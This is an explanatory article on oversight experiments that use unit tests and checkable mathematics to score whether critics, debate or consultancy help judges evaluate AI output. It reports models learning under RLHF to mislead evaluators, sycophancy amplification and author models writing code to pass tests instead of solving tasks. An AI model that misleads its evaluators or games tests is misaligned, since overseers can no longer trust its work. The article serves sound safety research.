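# Using unit-tested code and checkable mathematics to measure whether assistance improves judgments of AI output

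## Why oversight experiments need an answer key

An oversight experiment measures how accurately a judge, either a person or another AI model, evaluates an AI system's output. The experimenter usually compares judgments made with and without help. AI safety researchers run these experiments because developers train AI systems partly on such judgments, and approving bad work trains a system to produce more of it. To score the judge, experimenters need an independent record of which outputs were right. Tests for code and known answers to mathematics problems provide that record with little extra work, so a good deal of the research relies on them.

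Suppose a model, called the author model, is asked to write a program that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. Its program sorts the list and returns the second entry from the top. This correctly gives 5 for the list 3, 5, 8, but for 3, 8, 8 it gives 8 instead of 3. The judge reads the task and the program and decides whether to accept the program. Assistance is anything the experimenter gives the judge to improve that decision. One example is a critic, a model that points out possible faults, such as mishandling lists where the largest number appears twice. In a debate, two models (or two copies of one) defend and challenge the program in front of the judge. In a consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, one model argues for the program and nobody argues against it. The answer key records which answers count as correct. Here the experimenter makes it by running the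 program on test inputs. If one of those inputs has a repeated maximum, the program is marked wrong in the key, regardless of the judge's decision.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits Irving and colleagues with proposing debate in 2018 and Michael and colleagues with introducing consultancy as a baseline for it in 2023. In several early comparisons, the experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that this can make consultancy artificially weak, and they let the consultant defend the answer it produced. Two studies can therefore both report a gain "over consultancy" when they used different baselines.

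### How judgments become training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters look at two answers to the same request and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a numerical score that reproduces the raters' choices. In the most widely used version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

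$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the author model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Developers also use AI models as raters, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known result that, at its ideal end point, this process multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and rescales, where $r(y)$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose the author model produces a correct answer and an attractive wrong one equally often, and raters prefer the wrong one 60% of the time. The difference in scores is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The trained model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 88% at $\beta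 = 5$ and 98% at $\beta = 10$. The bias comes from the raters, and training only amplifies it. The paper proves that training makes a bad behavior more common exactly when, among the original model's answers, that behavior correlates positively with the weight $e^{\beta r(y)}$. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any behavior that can be scored.

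A judge who can be fooled is a worse problem in training than in ordinary use, where a mistake lets through one bad answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn that a model whose evaluator does not check carefully might learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed. Elasky and colleagues point out that a false acceptance (the judge accepts a wrong answer) teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer.

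Saunders and colleagues proposed that AI models help evaluators by writing critiques. This assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the original work. The assumption seems plausible for code, since confirming a reported bug is usually easier than finding it. But whether critiques improve evaluators' judgments has to be tested, and it is surprisingly easy to measure the wrong thing.

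### Correctness, approval and reward

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that are easily conflated as "performance". True correctness is what the developer wants. Human approval is how people judge the output, typically with little time. The training reward is the automatic score that reinforcement learning increases. It approximates human approval, which is itself only a guess at correctness.

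Their programming experiment measured true correctness, human approval and the training reward separately. The problems came from APPS, a collection of programming tasks with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. For human approval, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could write and run their own tests. A student approved a program by putting the chance that it was correct above 50%. The researchers found that such evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they based the training reward on passing the two easiest tests in the suite. This reward correlated with human approval (0.59) almost as well as the evaluators' judgments correlated with one another (0.63). True correctness correlated less well with human approval (0.49), and a fair number of the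 evaluators' judgments were wrong.

The paper's main finding, that RLHF taught models to mislead their evaluators, is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found what they consider major bugs in the training set-up, and the effect disappeared in the one setting they fixed and re-ran. The distinction between the three quantities does not depend on the outcome of this dispute.

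Suppose a critic joins an oversight experiment and the judge's approval rate rises from 60% to 75%. The judge may now recognize good programs that used to look suspicious, or the critic may have talked the judge into accepting bad ones. Approval looks the same in both cases, and so does any reward that imitates approval. Telling the two cases apart requires a measure of correctness. Wen and colleagues note that establishing correctness typically takes experts without a time limit, often several per item, which is too expensive at scale, so a test suite serves as a cheaper substitute.

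### Sandwiching

Safety researchers worry most about an AI system that outperforms everyone who might check it, and nobody has an answer key for that case. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes studying a small-scale version of the problem. Researchers "sandwich" a model between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first use demonstrations and feedback to train a model to write short functions. People who cannot program then try to get the same performance out of a model, with whatever tools and procedures the researchers can devise for them.

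Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a first test of the sandwiching proposal in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In their design, non-experts who cannot reliably do or check the task supervise a capable but unreliable model, and experts evaluate the outcome only at the end. For the experiment, they replaced the experts with an answer key, using the stored answers from two existing question sets, MMLU (exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long stories, here with a five-minute limit).

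Participants who could chat with a 2022 model got 75% of the exam questions right, compared with 57% for participants working alone and 66% for the model at its best. On the stories, the figures were 77%, 49% and 67%. When the participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Nobody could have detected this overconfidence without the answer key. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no overall advantage for added assistance over plain conversation with a modern model.

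### Why code and mathematics

Once a test suite exists, running it takes almost no effort. It gives the same result each time for the same program, unless the program behaves randomly, and no argument from a critic or a debater can change that result. The tests do reflect the opinion of whoever wrote them, but that opinion was fixed before the judging began and applies equally to every condition in the experiment. A final numerical answer in mathematics has the same advantages, and so does a formal proof that a computer can check.

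Saunders and colleagues used an early form of this approach in 2022. Besides summaries, which people had to evaluate, they gave their models synthetic tasks such as adding two six-digit numbers or satisfying a logical formula. Short hand-written programs could decide whether an answer was right and whether a critique of it was valid. Elasky and colleagues chose 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles for a similar reason, so that they could check the judge's labels against the truth.

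Cotra wanted researchers to work on "fuzzy" tasks, those with no simple automatic training signal, and wrote that a project counts less the more obvious its signal is. A test suite is a very obvious signal, so experimenters who use one give up some resemblance to the case they care about so that they can measure the result. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had no such check in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, where they kept the sandwich design but had non-experts specify websites. Their reference was a requirements document that a language model compiled from a real site, and in the main experiment another model judged how many of the requirements the finished specification met. They validated that scorer, but a reader has to trust two more models before trusting the result.

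Expert labels are the obvious alternative, but they are expensive and can be unreliable. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2,500 expert-written questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of advanced knowledge. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired and certified 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. On items where the original question or reference answer was wrong, the measured accuracy of eight models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the corrections. These questions are supposed to have one right answer. On fuzzier research tasks, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts that experts will keep disagreeing even after the task is broken into smaller pieces.

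Taking a majority vote among several models is cheaper, but the voters tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 of them scored 84%, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98% of the questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of independent judges:

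$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten model judges with a correlation of about 0.21, the formula gives 3.5.

Relying on one stronger model for the answer key does not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues also found shared errors among three frontier judges from different companies. Each was 91–93% accurate, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Shared errors are especially harmful in an oversight experiment because a critic that shares the key's mistakes will argue the judge into them, and the key will then mark those judgments correct. The experiment would show uplift, meaning a gain in the judge's score from assistance,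 even though the assistance had made the judgments worse.

Letting a model judge abstain from doubtful cases also does little to remove the need for an answer key. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses abstention because model judges without reference answers fail silently, but it sets the threshold for abstaining on a held-out set of questions with known answers.

### Why the judge must not see the key

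When a test suite can show whether a program is correct, a judge's verdict on that program is useful only as evidence about the judge and the assistance the judge had. Similarly, an optician asks a patient to read letters the optician already knows in order to test the patient's eyesight. The experimenter wants the evidence for the sake of other tasks that have no answer key.

The comparison also explains why the answer key is kept secret. A judge who has seen the test results can repeat them, and the score then reflects memory or reading ability. Leaks into training are harder to notice. If the author model trains on the tests, it can learn to pass them without doing what the task asks, and its remaining mistakes will increasingly be ones the tests cannot detect. A critic that trains on them may learn which programs fail this particular suite, a skill that is useless where there is no suite.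 In the comments under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra endorsed a strict rule for sandwiching that keeps the experts, and any data from them, completely out of the training process. The equivalent rule for code is to use the key only to score the judges.

Experiments have not always reserved the answer key for scoring. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the assisted work, so the direct benefit was probably small. But Bowman and colleagues concede that the feedback removed one of the main difficulties of oversight, which is recognizing without outside help when a method has become reliable enough to use. Experimenters can also use the key to choose the assistance, for example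 by trying twenty sets of instructions for the critic and reporting the one with the best score. This selection would be impossible on a task without an answer key.

A reader who meets an accuracy figure in this literature should ask what the answer key checks, what it misses, and who or what has had access to it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the key checked whether a program gave the expected output on some 34 inputs. It missed any bug that those inputs did not trigger, along with insecure or unreadable code. A key made of final answers in mathematics misses wrong reasoning that ends at the right number. The author model in Wen and colleagues' experiment had trained on two of the tests in the suite, so only the other 32 or so checked its programs on cases it had not trained on.

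## Choosing the tasks and assembling the answers to be judged

Even with a perfect answer key, an experiment has little room to show that assistance helps if the judge gets nearly every case right alone. Suppose an unassisted judge evaluates 100 programs and gets 95 right. Flawless assistance could add only five percentage points. A critic that halved the judge's mistakes would add 2.5, about the standard error of the original 95%, so the experiment could easily miss the improvement. This is a ceiling effect. In a floor effect, the tasks are so hard that the judge is guessing and the critic cannot find the faults either.

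Experimenters look for tasks hard enough that the unaided judge often errs and the author model sometimes fails, but not so hard that the model never succeeds. The assistance also has to contain something the judge would not have worked out alone.

A pilot can quickly show whether the author model produces a suitable mix of correct and incorrect answers. In debates that Elasky and Nakasako ran for a study published in February 2026, two copies of a model each wrote a solution and then argued about them. With GPT-5-mini, both solutions were correct in 82% of rounds on the programming tasks of BigCodeBench+ but in only 44% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the figures were 67% and 6%, respectively. When both solutions are correct in 82% of rounds, a judge can look competent by accepting everything, and when the figure is 6%, a judge can do well by distrusting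 everything.

The choice of tasks can reverse a finding. Elasky and Nakasako tried picking the best of four candidate speeches for each debater or consultant. In one format with GPT-5-mini, this helped debate 10.5 points more than it helped consultancy on the puzzles, but 1.9 points less on the programming tasks. They trusted the puzzle result more because GPT-5-mini was close to the ceiling on the programming tasks.

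Researchers should check separately whether the assistance has anything to add. In their later study, Elasky and colleagues asked the critic to classify answers as right or wrong and compared its performance with that of a judge who saw only the answer. Debate helped in the three model pairings where the critic was clearly the better classifier and had no effect in the two where they did about equally well. The judge's own ability to solve the tasks was a poor predictor of whether debate would help. Debate helped a judge that solved 12.5% of the puzzles but had no effect for one that solved 59% of the programming problems. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a rewritten account of the work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead say that the judge needs a minimum level of capability for debate to help. Five pairings are too few to tell these explanations apart, so a careful pilot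 would measure both the critic's advantage in classifying answers and the judge's capability.

### Drawing pairs of passing and failing programs

Suppose an experimenter has 200 programming problems with test suites and samples 50 programs per problem from the author model, 10,000 in all. The experimenter runs the tests on every program, then draws one passing and one failing program from each problem that has both. The judge has to say which is which. Guessing is right 50% of the time, and knowing which problems are hard does not help, since both programs answer the same problem.

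If the author model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ sampled programs include at least one pass and one failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The table applies this to an invented but plausible mix of problems, comparing 50 programs per problem with two.

| Number of problems | Author model's success rate | Expected pairs, 2 programs per problem | Expected pairs, 50 programs per problem |
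|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 50 | 2% | 2 | 32 |
| 50 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **200** | | **22** | **72** |

More than half of the problems produce no pairs however many programs the experimenter samples. Heavy sampling more than triples the number of pairs, but it also raises the share that come from problems the model fails 98% of the time, from about 9% with two programs per problem to 44% with 50. On those problems, the failing program contains a mistake that the model makes almost every time, and a critic built from the same model will probably make it too. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, suspected a similar problem when their critics failed to help people with heavily sampled competition programs.

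Many experimenters will want to go further and keep only the pairs that people find difficult. Suppose that one failing program in 50 is convincing. An experimenter who draws a single failing program per problem gets a convincing one on 2% of problems. With 49 failing programs to choose from, at least one is convincing on 63% of problems, so keeping the difficult pairs produces a set full of unusually deceptive failures.

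This screening may be what a safety researcher wants, since a capable and dishonest model would also produce convincing failures. But the screened pairs no longer represent the programs the author model usually writes. A critic could be worthless on these pairs and very useful to someone reviewing ordinary output, or the other way round. The easiest remedy is to record the author model's success rate on each problem, report the judges' accuracy separately for easy and hard problems, and include some pairs drawn without screening.

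Faults in the answer key also matter more when the model rarely succeeds. If a test suite wrongly passes 1% of incorrect programs, about 1% of the passing programs are wrong when the model is right half the time, but about half are wrong when it is right 1% of the time. When one of these wrong programs is paired with a failing one, both are incorrect, and a judge who prefers the "failing" program for good reasons is marked wrong.

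Taking one pair per problem is usually a better use of a judge's time than taking many. A problem with 25 passing and 25 failing programs yields 625 pairs, but a judge who misunderstands the problem will probably get most of them wrong.

A more basic limitation of pairs is that the judge knows one of the two programs is right. A developer checking a single program has no such guarantee. Pairs also fix the share of correct answers at one half, which simplifies scoring but rarely matches real use.

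### Natural and inserted errors

Failing programs sampled from a model contain natural errors. The tests show that something is wrong, and on which input, but they do not show which line is at fault or how serious the fault is. The alternative is to take a working program and insert a bug. The experimenter then knows where the bug is, can choose its severity, and has two versions of the program that differ in one respect. (It is still necessary to run the tests on both versions, since the original may have been broken already and the change may turn out to be harmless.)

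McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to model-written code and also collected natural bugs that reviewers had already noticed. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. But every natural bug in the comparison had already been caught by someone, so the result does not show that natural bugs in general are easy to spot. Knowing the bug made scoring more reliable, because raters agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than on which of two critiques was better.

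The drawback of inserting bugs is that they are less realistic. McAleese and colleagues say that the inserted bugs were quite different from the errors language models make, and that their critic, trained mostly on inserted bugs, learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. A contractor editing a working program tends to make a local change, whereas a model may misread the task and write a tidy program for a different one, leaving no single faulty line to point to.

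An experimenter who knows what the error is can score the judge's reasons as well as the verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026, presented at AAAI) provides a collection of questions and long written solutions for this purpose, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and, for most of the flawed ones, recorded where or how the reasoning fails. The medical errors are real model mistakes on questions chosen to be difficult, while experts wrote the flawed science solutions and a language model wrote the flawed mathematics solutions.

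The researchers then asked models from 2024 and 2025 to decide whether a solution was flawed and to identify the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the flaw. In one coding test, the model read a programming problem, a proposed program and an argument about whether the program was correct. The best model scored 0.97 out of 1 at deciding whether the argument had reached the right verdict (an F1 score, which both false positives and false negatives lower). When the argument was flawed, the best model identified the flaw 77% of the time. Among arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, the best model found the flaw in only 40% of cases, and human experts found it in 26%.

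That last figure calls for some caution because experts often disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments, and another language model decided whether two descriptions of an error matched. Still, a judge can reject a bad program because of a bug the program does not have, and be scored as correct if the answer key contains only test results. An experimenter who wants to detect this needs inserted bugs or expert labels for at least part of the task set.

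Recchia and colleagues also say that, besides reliable labels, an experiment run entirely with models needs a weak model as judge and a better but imperfect model as author. On several of their datasets, the models they tested varied enough in ability to fill both roles. They concede that introduced flaws are somewhat artificial and may differ from those that a deceptive model, or one trained to win debates, would produce.

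### The judge's position

How hard a program is to judge depends on what the judge is allowed to do. Limiting the judge's time is the simplest way to adjust the difficulty. Wen and colleagues allowed ten minutes per program, while the contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique. With a short limit, judges make errors that the assistance can correct, but some of the improvement may then come from saving them time, and a developer could get that part by paying reviewers to work longer.

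Whether judges may run code matters more, because a judge who can run a program can rebuild part of the answer key. If a critic claims that a program fails on an empty list, this judge can check in seconds, while a judge who can only read has to trace the execution by hand. Allowing judges to run code is realistic for present-day review, and it favors critics that supply concrete inputs. Forbidding it better imitates judging work that nobody can execute, such as a research plan.

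Experimenters also have to decide what puts the judge at a disadvantage. In many early debate experiments, the judge could not see the story the questions were about, but the debaters could quote from it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from retrieving evidence. With code, the judge normally sees the whole task and program and lacks only the skill to evaluate them. This is closer to the problem of supervising a system that understands things its supervisors do not.

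The arguing models also need positions to defend. With a pass/fail pair, the experimenter can assign one debater to each program, which guarantees that one defends the correct answer and the other attacks it. But the model assigned the wrong program may recognize that it is wrong, and may argue for it badly or refuse. If the models choose their own positions, they defend wrong answers only when they make mistakes, so the tasks have to be hard enough to produce mistakes. Free choice also allows cases in which all the models are wrong. In one of Elasky and Nakasako's formats on the programming tasks, the judge reached the correct verdict in 11% of such rounds under debate, compared with 62% under consultancy. An experiment built on pass/fail pairs could not have found this, because one of the two programs always counts as correct.

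### The NYU pilots

Researchers at New York University tried to create a very large gap in skill, and explain in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* why they gave up. For each question, judges with no programming experience, five in all, saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would return. GPT-4 had generated the wrong output. The judges could not run the code but could search the web. In debate, one model argued for each output. In consultancy, a single model argued for an output picked at random, so it often argued for the wrong one.

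The consultancy condition also served as a check on the design. The researchers wanted to simulate an AI that can exploit a judge's ignorance, so if the design worked, a consultant arguing for the wrong output would regularly fool the judges.

That hardly ever happened. In the first pilot, which used GPT-4 Turbo and easy functions from the HumanEval collection, the judges were right in all ten consultancies and in eight of ten debates. On average, they gave the correct output a probability of 84% when the consultant argued for it and 80% when the consultant argued against it, so the consultant's side made almost no difference. One judge worked through the function by hand. Another became suspicious when a consultant defended its answer with a "metaphorical" reading of the code.

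Both debate verdicts marked wrong concerned the same function. It looks like a routine for converting a number to another base, but it subtracts the base where an ordinary conversion divides by it. For the number 8 and base 3, it returns 222, while a real conversion gives 22. If two wrong verdicts fell at random among the 20 sessions, both would land in debate 24% of the time, so the pilot is no evidence that debate is worse.

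For the second pilot, the researchers used harder problems from APPS and switched to Claude 3 Opus. The judges were right in nine of ten consultancies and eight of ten debates. Their average confidence in the correct output was higher when the consultant argued against it (87.5%) than when the consultant argued for it (about 66%). This is the opposite of what the design needed, but the overall average implies that only two of the ten consultants argued against the correct output, so the difference is weak evidence.

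The models' safety training was part of the problem. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers had to remove all such language. On easy questions it still often refused, or argued for the correct output when assigned the wrong one. It refused less often on harder questions, but then the model defending the correct output made many more mistakes. The researchers also gave the models step-by-step records of the program's execution, doctored for the side defending the wrong output, but this helped only slightly. They found no level of difficulty at which these models could argue persuasively for the wrong output and reliably for the correct one.

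The judges also rarely used the search tool, averaging about one to two searches per session, and some searched for a variable name as if it were part of the programming language. This mattered because a skilled liar could invent false but consistent rules for Python, which judges could detect only by checking outside information.

The researchers dropped the project in this form, but they do not count it as a negative result for debate because they think the high accuracy under consultancy shows that the setting was invalid. That seems right, and before comparing forms of assistance, it is worth checking whether an advocate for the wrong answer can fool the judge. The researchers suggest using models without the usual training against deception, or training a model specifically to argue for wrong answers.

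### Saturation and contamination

A task set that passes all these checks can fail them a few months later if it becomes saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of the tasks and so produce almost no errors for a judge to catch. This happened in about a year to FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for the later GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 97.6% for that model. The same month, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI had solved every problem at least once and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

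Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a June 2026 update corrected 12 problems and removed seven, but changes on that scale cannot account for a rise from 13% to 97.6%. An experimenter using GPT-5 Pro to write the answers would have had six correct answers and 42 wrong ones. The latest score means one wrong answer among the 41 private problems.

ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle set in Elasky and colleagues' study of May 2026, has also become too easy. The models that wrote the answers for that study solved 60.5% and 62.5% of its puzzles, which suits an oversight experiment well. By September, OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, a rate that would leave about six errors in a set of 120. Elasky and colleagues had already found in the spring that most of the benchmarks they surveyed either were saturated or had unreliable labels.

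An experimenter can keep a saturated set useful by using an older author model and a weaker judge. The comparison is still valid, but the models it tests are no longer the ones developers most need to oversee. Switching to harder tasks can leave almost no correct answers to judge. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026 and asked five AI systems to prove or disprove them in a computer-checkable form. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero.

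A May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* argues that new benchmarks must give up at least one of four features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the models. Oversight experimenters can give up some of these more easily than others. Longer tasks mainly cost more money, but without easy grading, experimenters have no inexpensive way to establish which answers are correct.

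Contamination, where a model was trained on the tasks or their answers, can affect every participant in an oversight experiment. An author model that has memorized the published solution makes fewer mistakes, and a judge that has memorized it needs less help. A critic may detect an inserted bug because the line differs from the version it memorized, which would look like skill at finding bugs.

OpenAI's results on software vulnerabilities suggest how much prior exposure to the tasks could raise scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have seen these vulnerabilities before, OpenAI built a second version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months, on which the model scored 39.0%. The previous model scored 78.5% on the original version and 5.5% on the second. The newer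 vulnerabilities may also be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

A cleaner check for contamination compares a model's scores on problems its developer has had access to with its scores on similar problems the developer has not. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original version, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI held back, the reverse of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had all the problems but only some of the solutions, and the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. With a few dozen problems, even a 30-point gap can be due to chance, so an experimenter with a small task set is better off writing new problems than testing old ones for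 leaks.

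## Using a test suite as the answer key: what passing does and does not show

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected result, a check called an assertion. If every assertion in the suite holds, the program passes and the answer key records it as correct, even though the suite has checked it only on the chosen inputs.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a century year such as 1900 must also be divisible by 400. The author model writes a single line, in which `%` gives the remainder after division:

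```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The suite tests a leap-year function on 2020, 2023 and 2024. The function correctly returns true, false and true, and the tests run every line of it. But it also returns true for 1900, which was not a leap year.

The function is wrong for three years in every 400. A tester who drew 100 years at random would have a 53% chance of catching the mistake, while one who thought of century years could catch it with a single test. As a rough rule, if a program passes $n$ randomly drawn tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about $3/n$ of inputs drawn the same way. Most suites do not support even this claim, because people usually pick the inputs by hand.

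### Coverage and mutation testing

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes at the program's decision points that occur during the tests, so an `if` is fully covered only when its condition has been both true and false during the tests. Both measures are useful for finding code that no test reaches, but they don't depend on what the tests check, so a suite with no assertions can have full coverage.

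The leap-year function has full line and branch coverage because its mistake is a missing rule, and missing code cannot show up as code that never ran. It helps to measure coverage on a correct reference solution instead:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return year % 400 == 0
    return year % 4 == 0
```

None of the three test years triggers the century rule, so a coverage report would show that the rule is untested. If the tester then adds the year 2000, every line of the reference solution runs, and its one condition is true in some tests and false in others. The faulty function still passes because it correctly identifies 2000 as a leap year.

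Mutation testing would have found the gap. A tool makes many copies of the reference solution, each with one small fault, and counts how many of these "mutants" fail at least one test. One mutant might return true for every century year and so behave exactly like the faulty function. It passes all four tests, which tells the tester that a test is missing. Adding a test for 1900 makes the mutant fail.

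Some mutants are harmless, however. Replacing 100 with 25 in the reference solution doesn't change its output, because a year divisible by 25 but not by 100 is never a leap year. No test can reject that mutant, and someone has to work out why. Mutants, like inserted bugs, are mostly local changes, so a suite that rejects them all may still accept a program written for a slightly different task.

### Two kinds of error in the key

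A false pass is a wrong program that the key marks correct. In the leap-year example, the suite lacked an edge case. In other suites the faulty code never runs, or it runs but the assertion is too weak, as when a test checks that a function returns a list but not what the list contains. (An author model may also write for the tests on purpose instead of doing the task.)

A false fail is a correct program that the key marks wrong. Often the tests require something the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name or error message. In other cases, the description allows two readings and the tests accept only one. A correct program can also fail because it exceeds a time limit or because a test is flaky, meaning that it passes on some runs and fails on others with the same program.

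Researchers measure these errors by running the tests on programs whose correctness they already know:

$$\text{false-pass rate} = \frac{\text{wrong programs that pass}}{\text{all wrong programs}} \qquad \text{false-fail rate} = \frac{\text{correct programs that fail}}{\text{all correct programs}}$$

Many papers, among them *AetherCode* (2025), report the complements of these two numbers, the true negative rate and the true positive rate.

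Some published audits report the false-pass rate, while others report the share of passing programs that are wrong. The two can differ widely because the second also depends on how often the author model writes correct programs.

### Better inputs matter more than more inputs

The early evidence comes from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. Its system, EvalPlus, had ChatGPT write awkward inputs and then altered them mechanically, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. It compared each program's output with the reference solution's on an average of 764 inputs per task.

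With more tests, measured success rates for 26 models fell by up to 19–29%, depending on how many attempts a model was allowed. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT moved ahead of it. One solution that had wrongly passed the original tests was a ChatGPT function meant to return the elements shared by two lists, in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order, but the order happened to survive on the short lists in those tests. Liu and colleagues also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

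A subset averaging 16 tests per task was about as effective as the full 764, so the improvement had come mostly from a few well-chosen inputs.

Programming contests allow a more direct measurement, because contest sites have collected millions of submissions with known verdicts. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 1.72 million of them to check the tests in CodeContests, a widely used set of contest problems. Contest sites keep their official tests private, so most of the tests in CodeContests were made by altering existing inputs. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems compared, these tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions.

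The two main causes were invalid test inputs and an answer key that accepted only one answer even though many problems have several right ones. About a third of the test inputs broke the rules of their problem, for example by including a loop in a graph that was supposed to have none.

CodeContests+ replaces the old tests with programs that a language model writes for each problem. A generator produces inputs, a validator rejects any input that violates the stated constraints, and a checker determines whether an output is acceptable when a problem has several correct answers. A known correct solution supplies the expected outputs. With about 25 tests per problem, over 80% more problems met the quality threshold than with the old suites of about 100 tests. But the system has no automatic way to detect a validator that omits a constraint.

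In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on about 11 million submissions. They found a false-pass rate of 18.5% for the original tests, 10.7% for the largest version of CodeContests+ and 9.1% for their own tests, which also failed 10.6% of correct submissions. They had revised their tests after each mistake on known submissions and then scored them on the same pool, so the error rates on new programs are probably higher. The same caution applies to *AetherCode*, where experts curated the tests until they classified every collected solution correctly. People wrote the contest submissions, and models may make different mistakes.

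These rates matter for the debate results because Elasky and colleagues took the programming problems for their main study from CodeContests+. If the dataset's false-pass rate for human submissions held for their study, about 4–5% of the programs recorded as correct in their answer key would be wrong. The share could be higher, since the examples they print with test results list ten tests per program, fewer than half the average in even the smallest released version of the dataset.

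### SWE-bench Verified

Contest problems are short and self-contained, whereas in SWE-bench a model has to write a patch (a change to the code) for a real issue in an open-source Python project. The tests come from the project's developers, who wrote them alongside their own fix. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked. But developers write such tests to confirm one particular patch, while an answer key has to separate all correct patches from all wrong ones.

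In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined 877 passing patches from three AI systems. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to reveal differences in behavior between each patch and the developers' fix, and found differences for 29.6% of the patches.

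Different behavior is not always wrong. The researchers sampled 77 of these patches and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not settle the other 51. Counting only the errors found by this method, the share of passing patches that are wrong would be about 8% if the unsettled patches were all correct and about 28% if they were all wrong.

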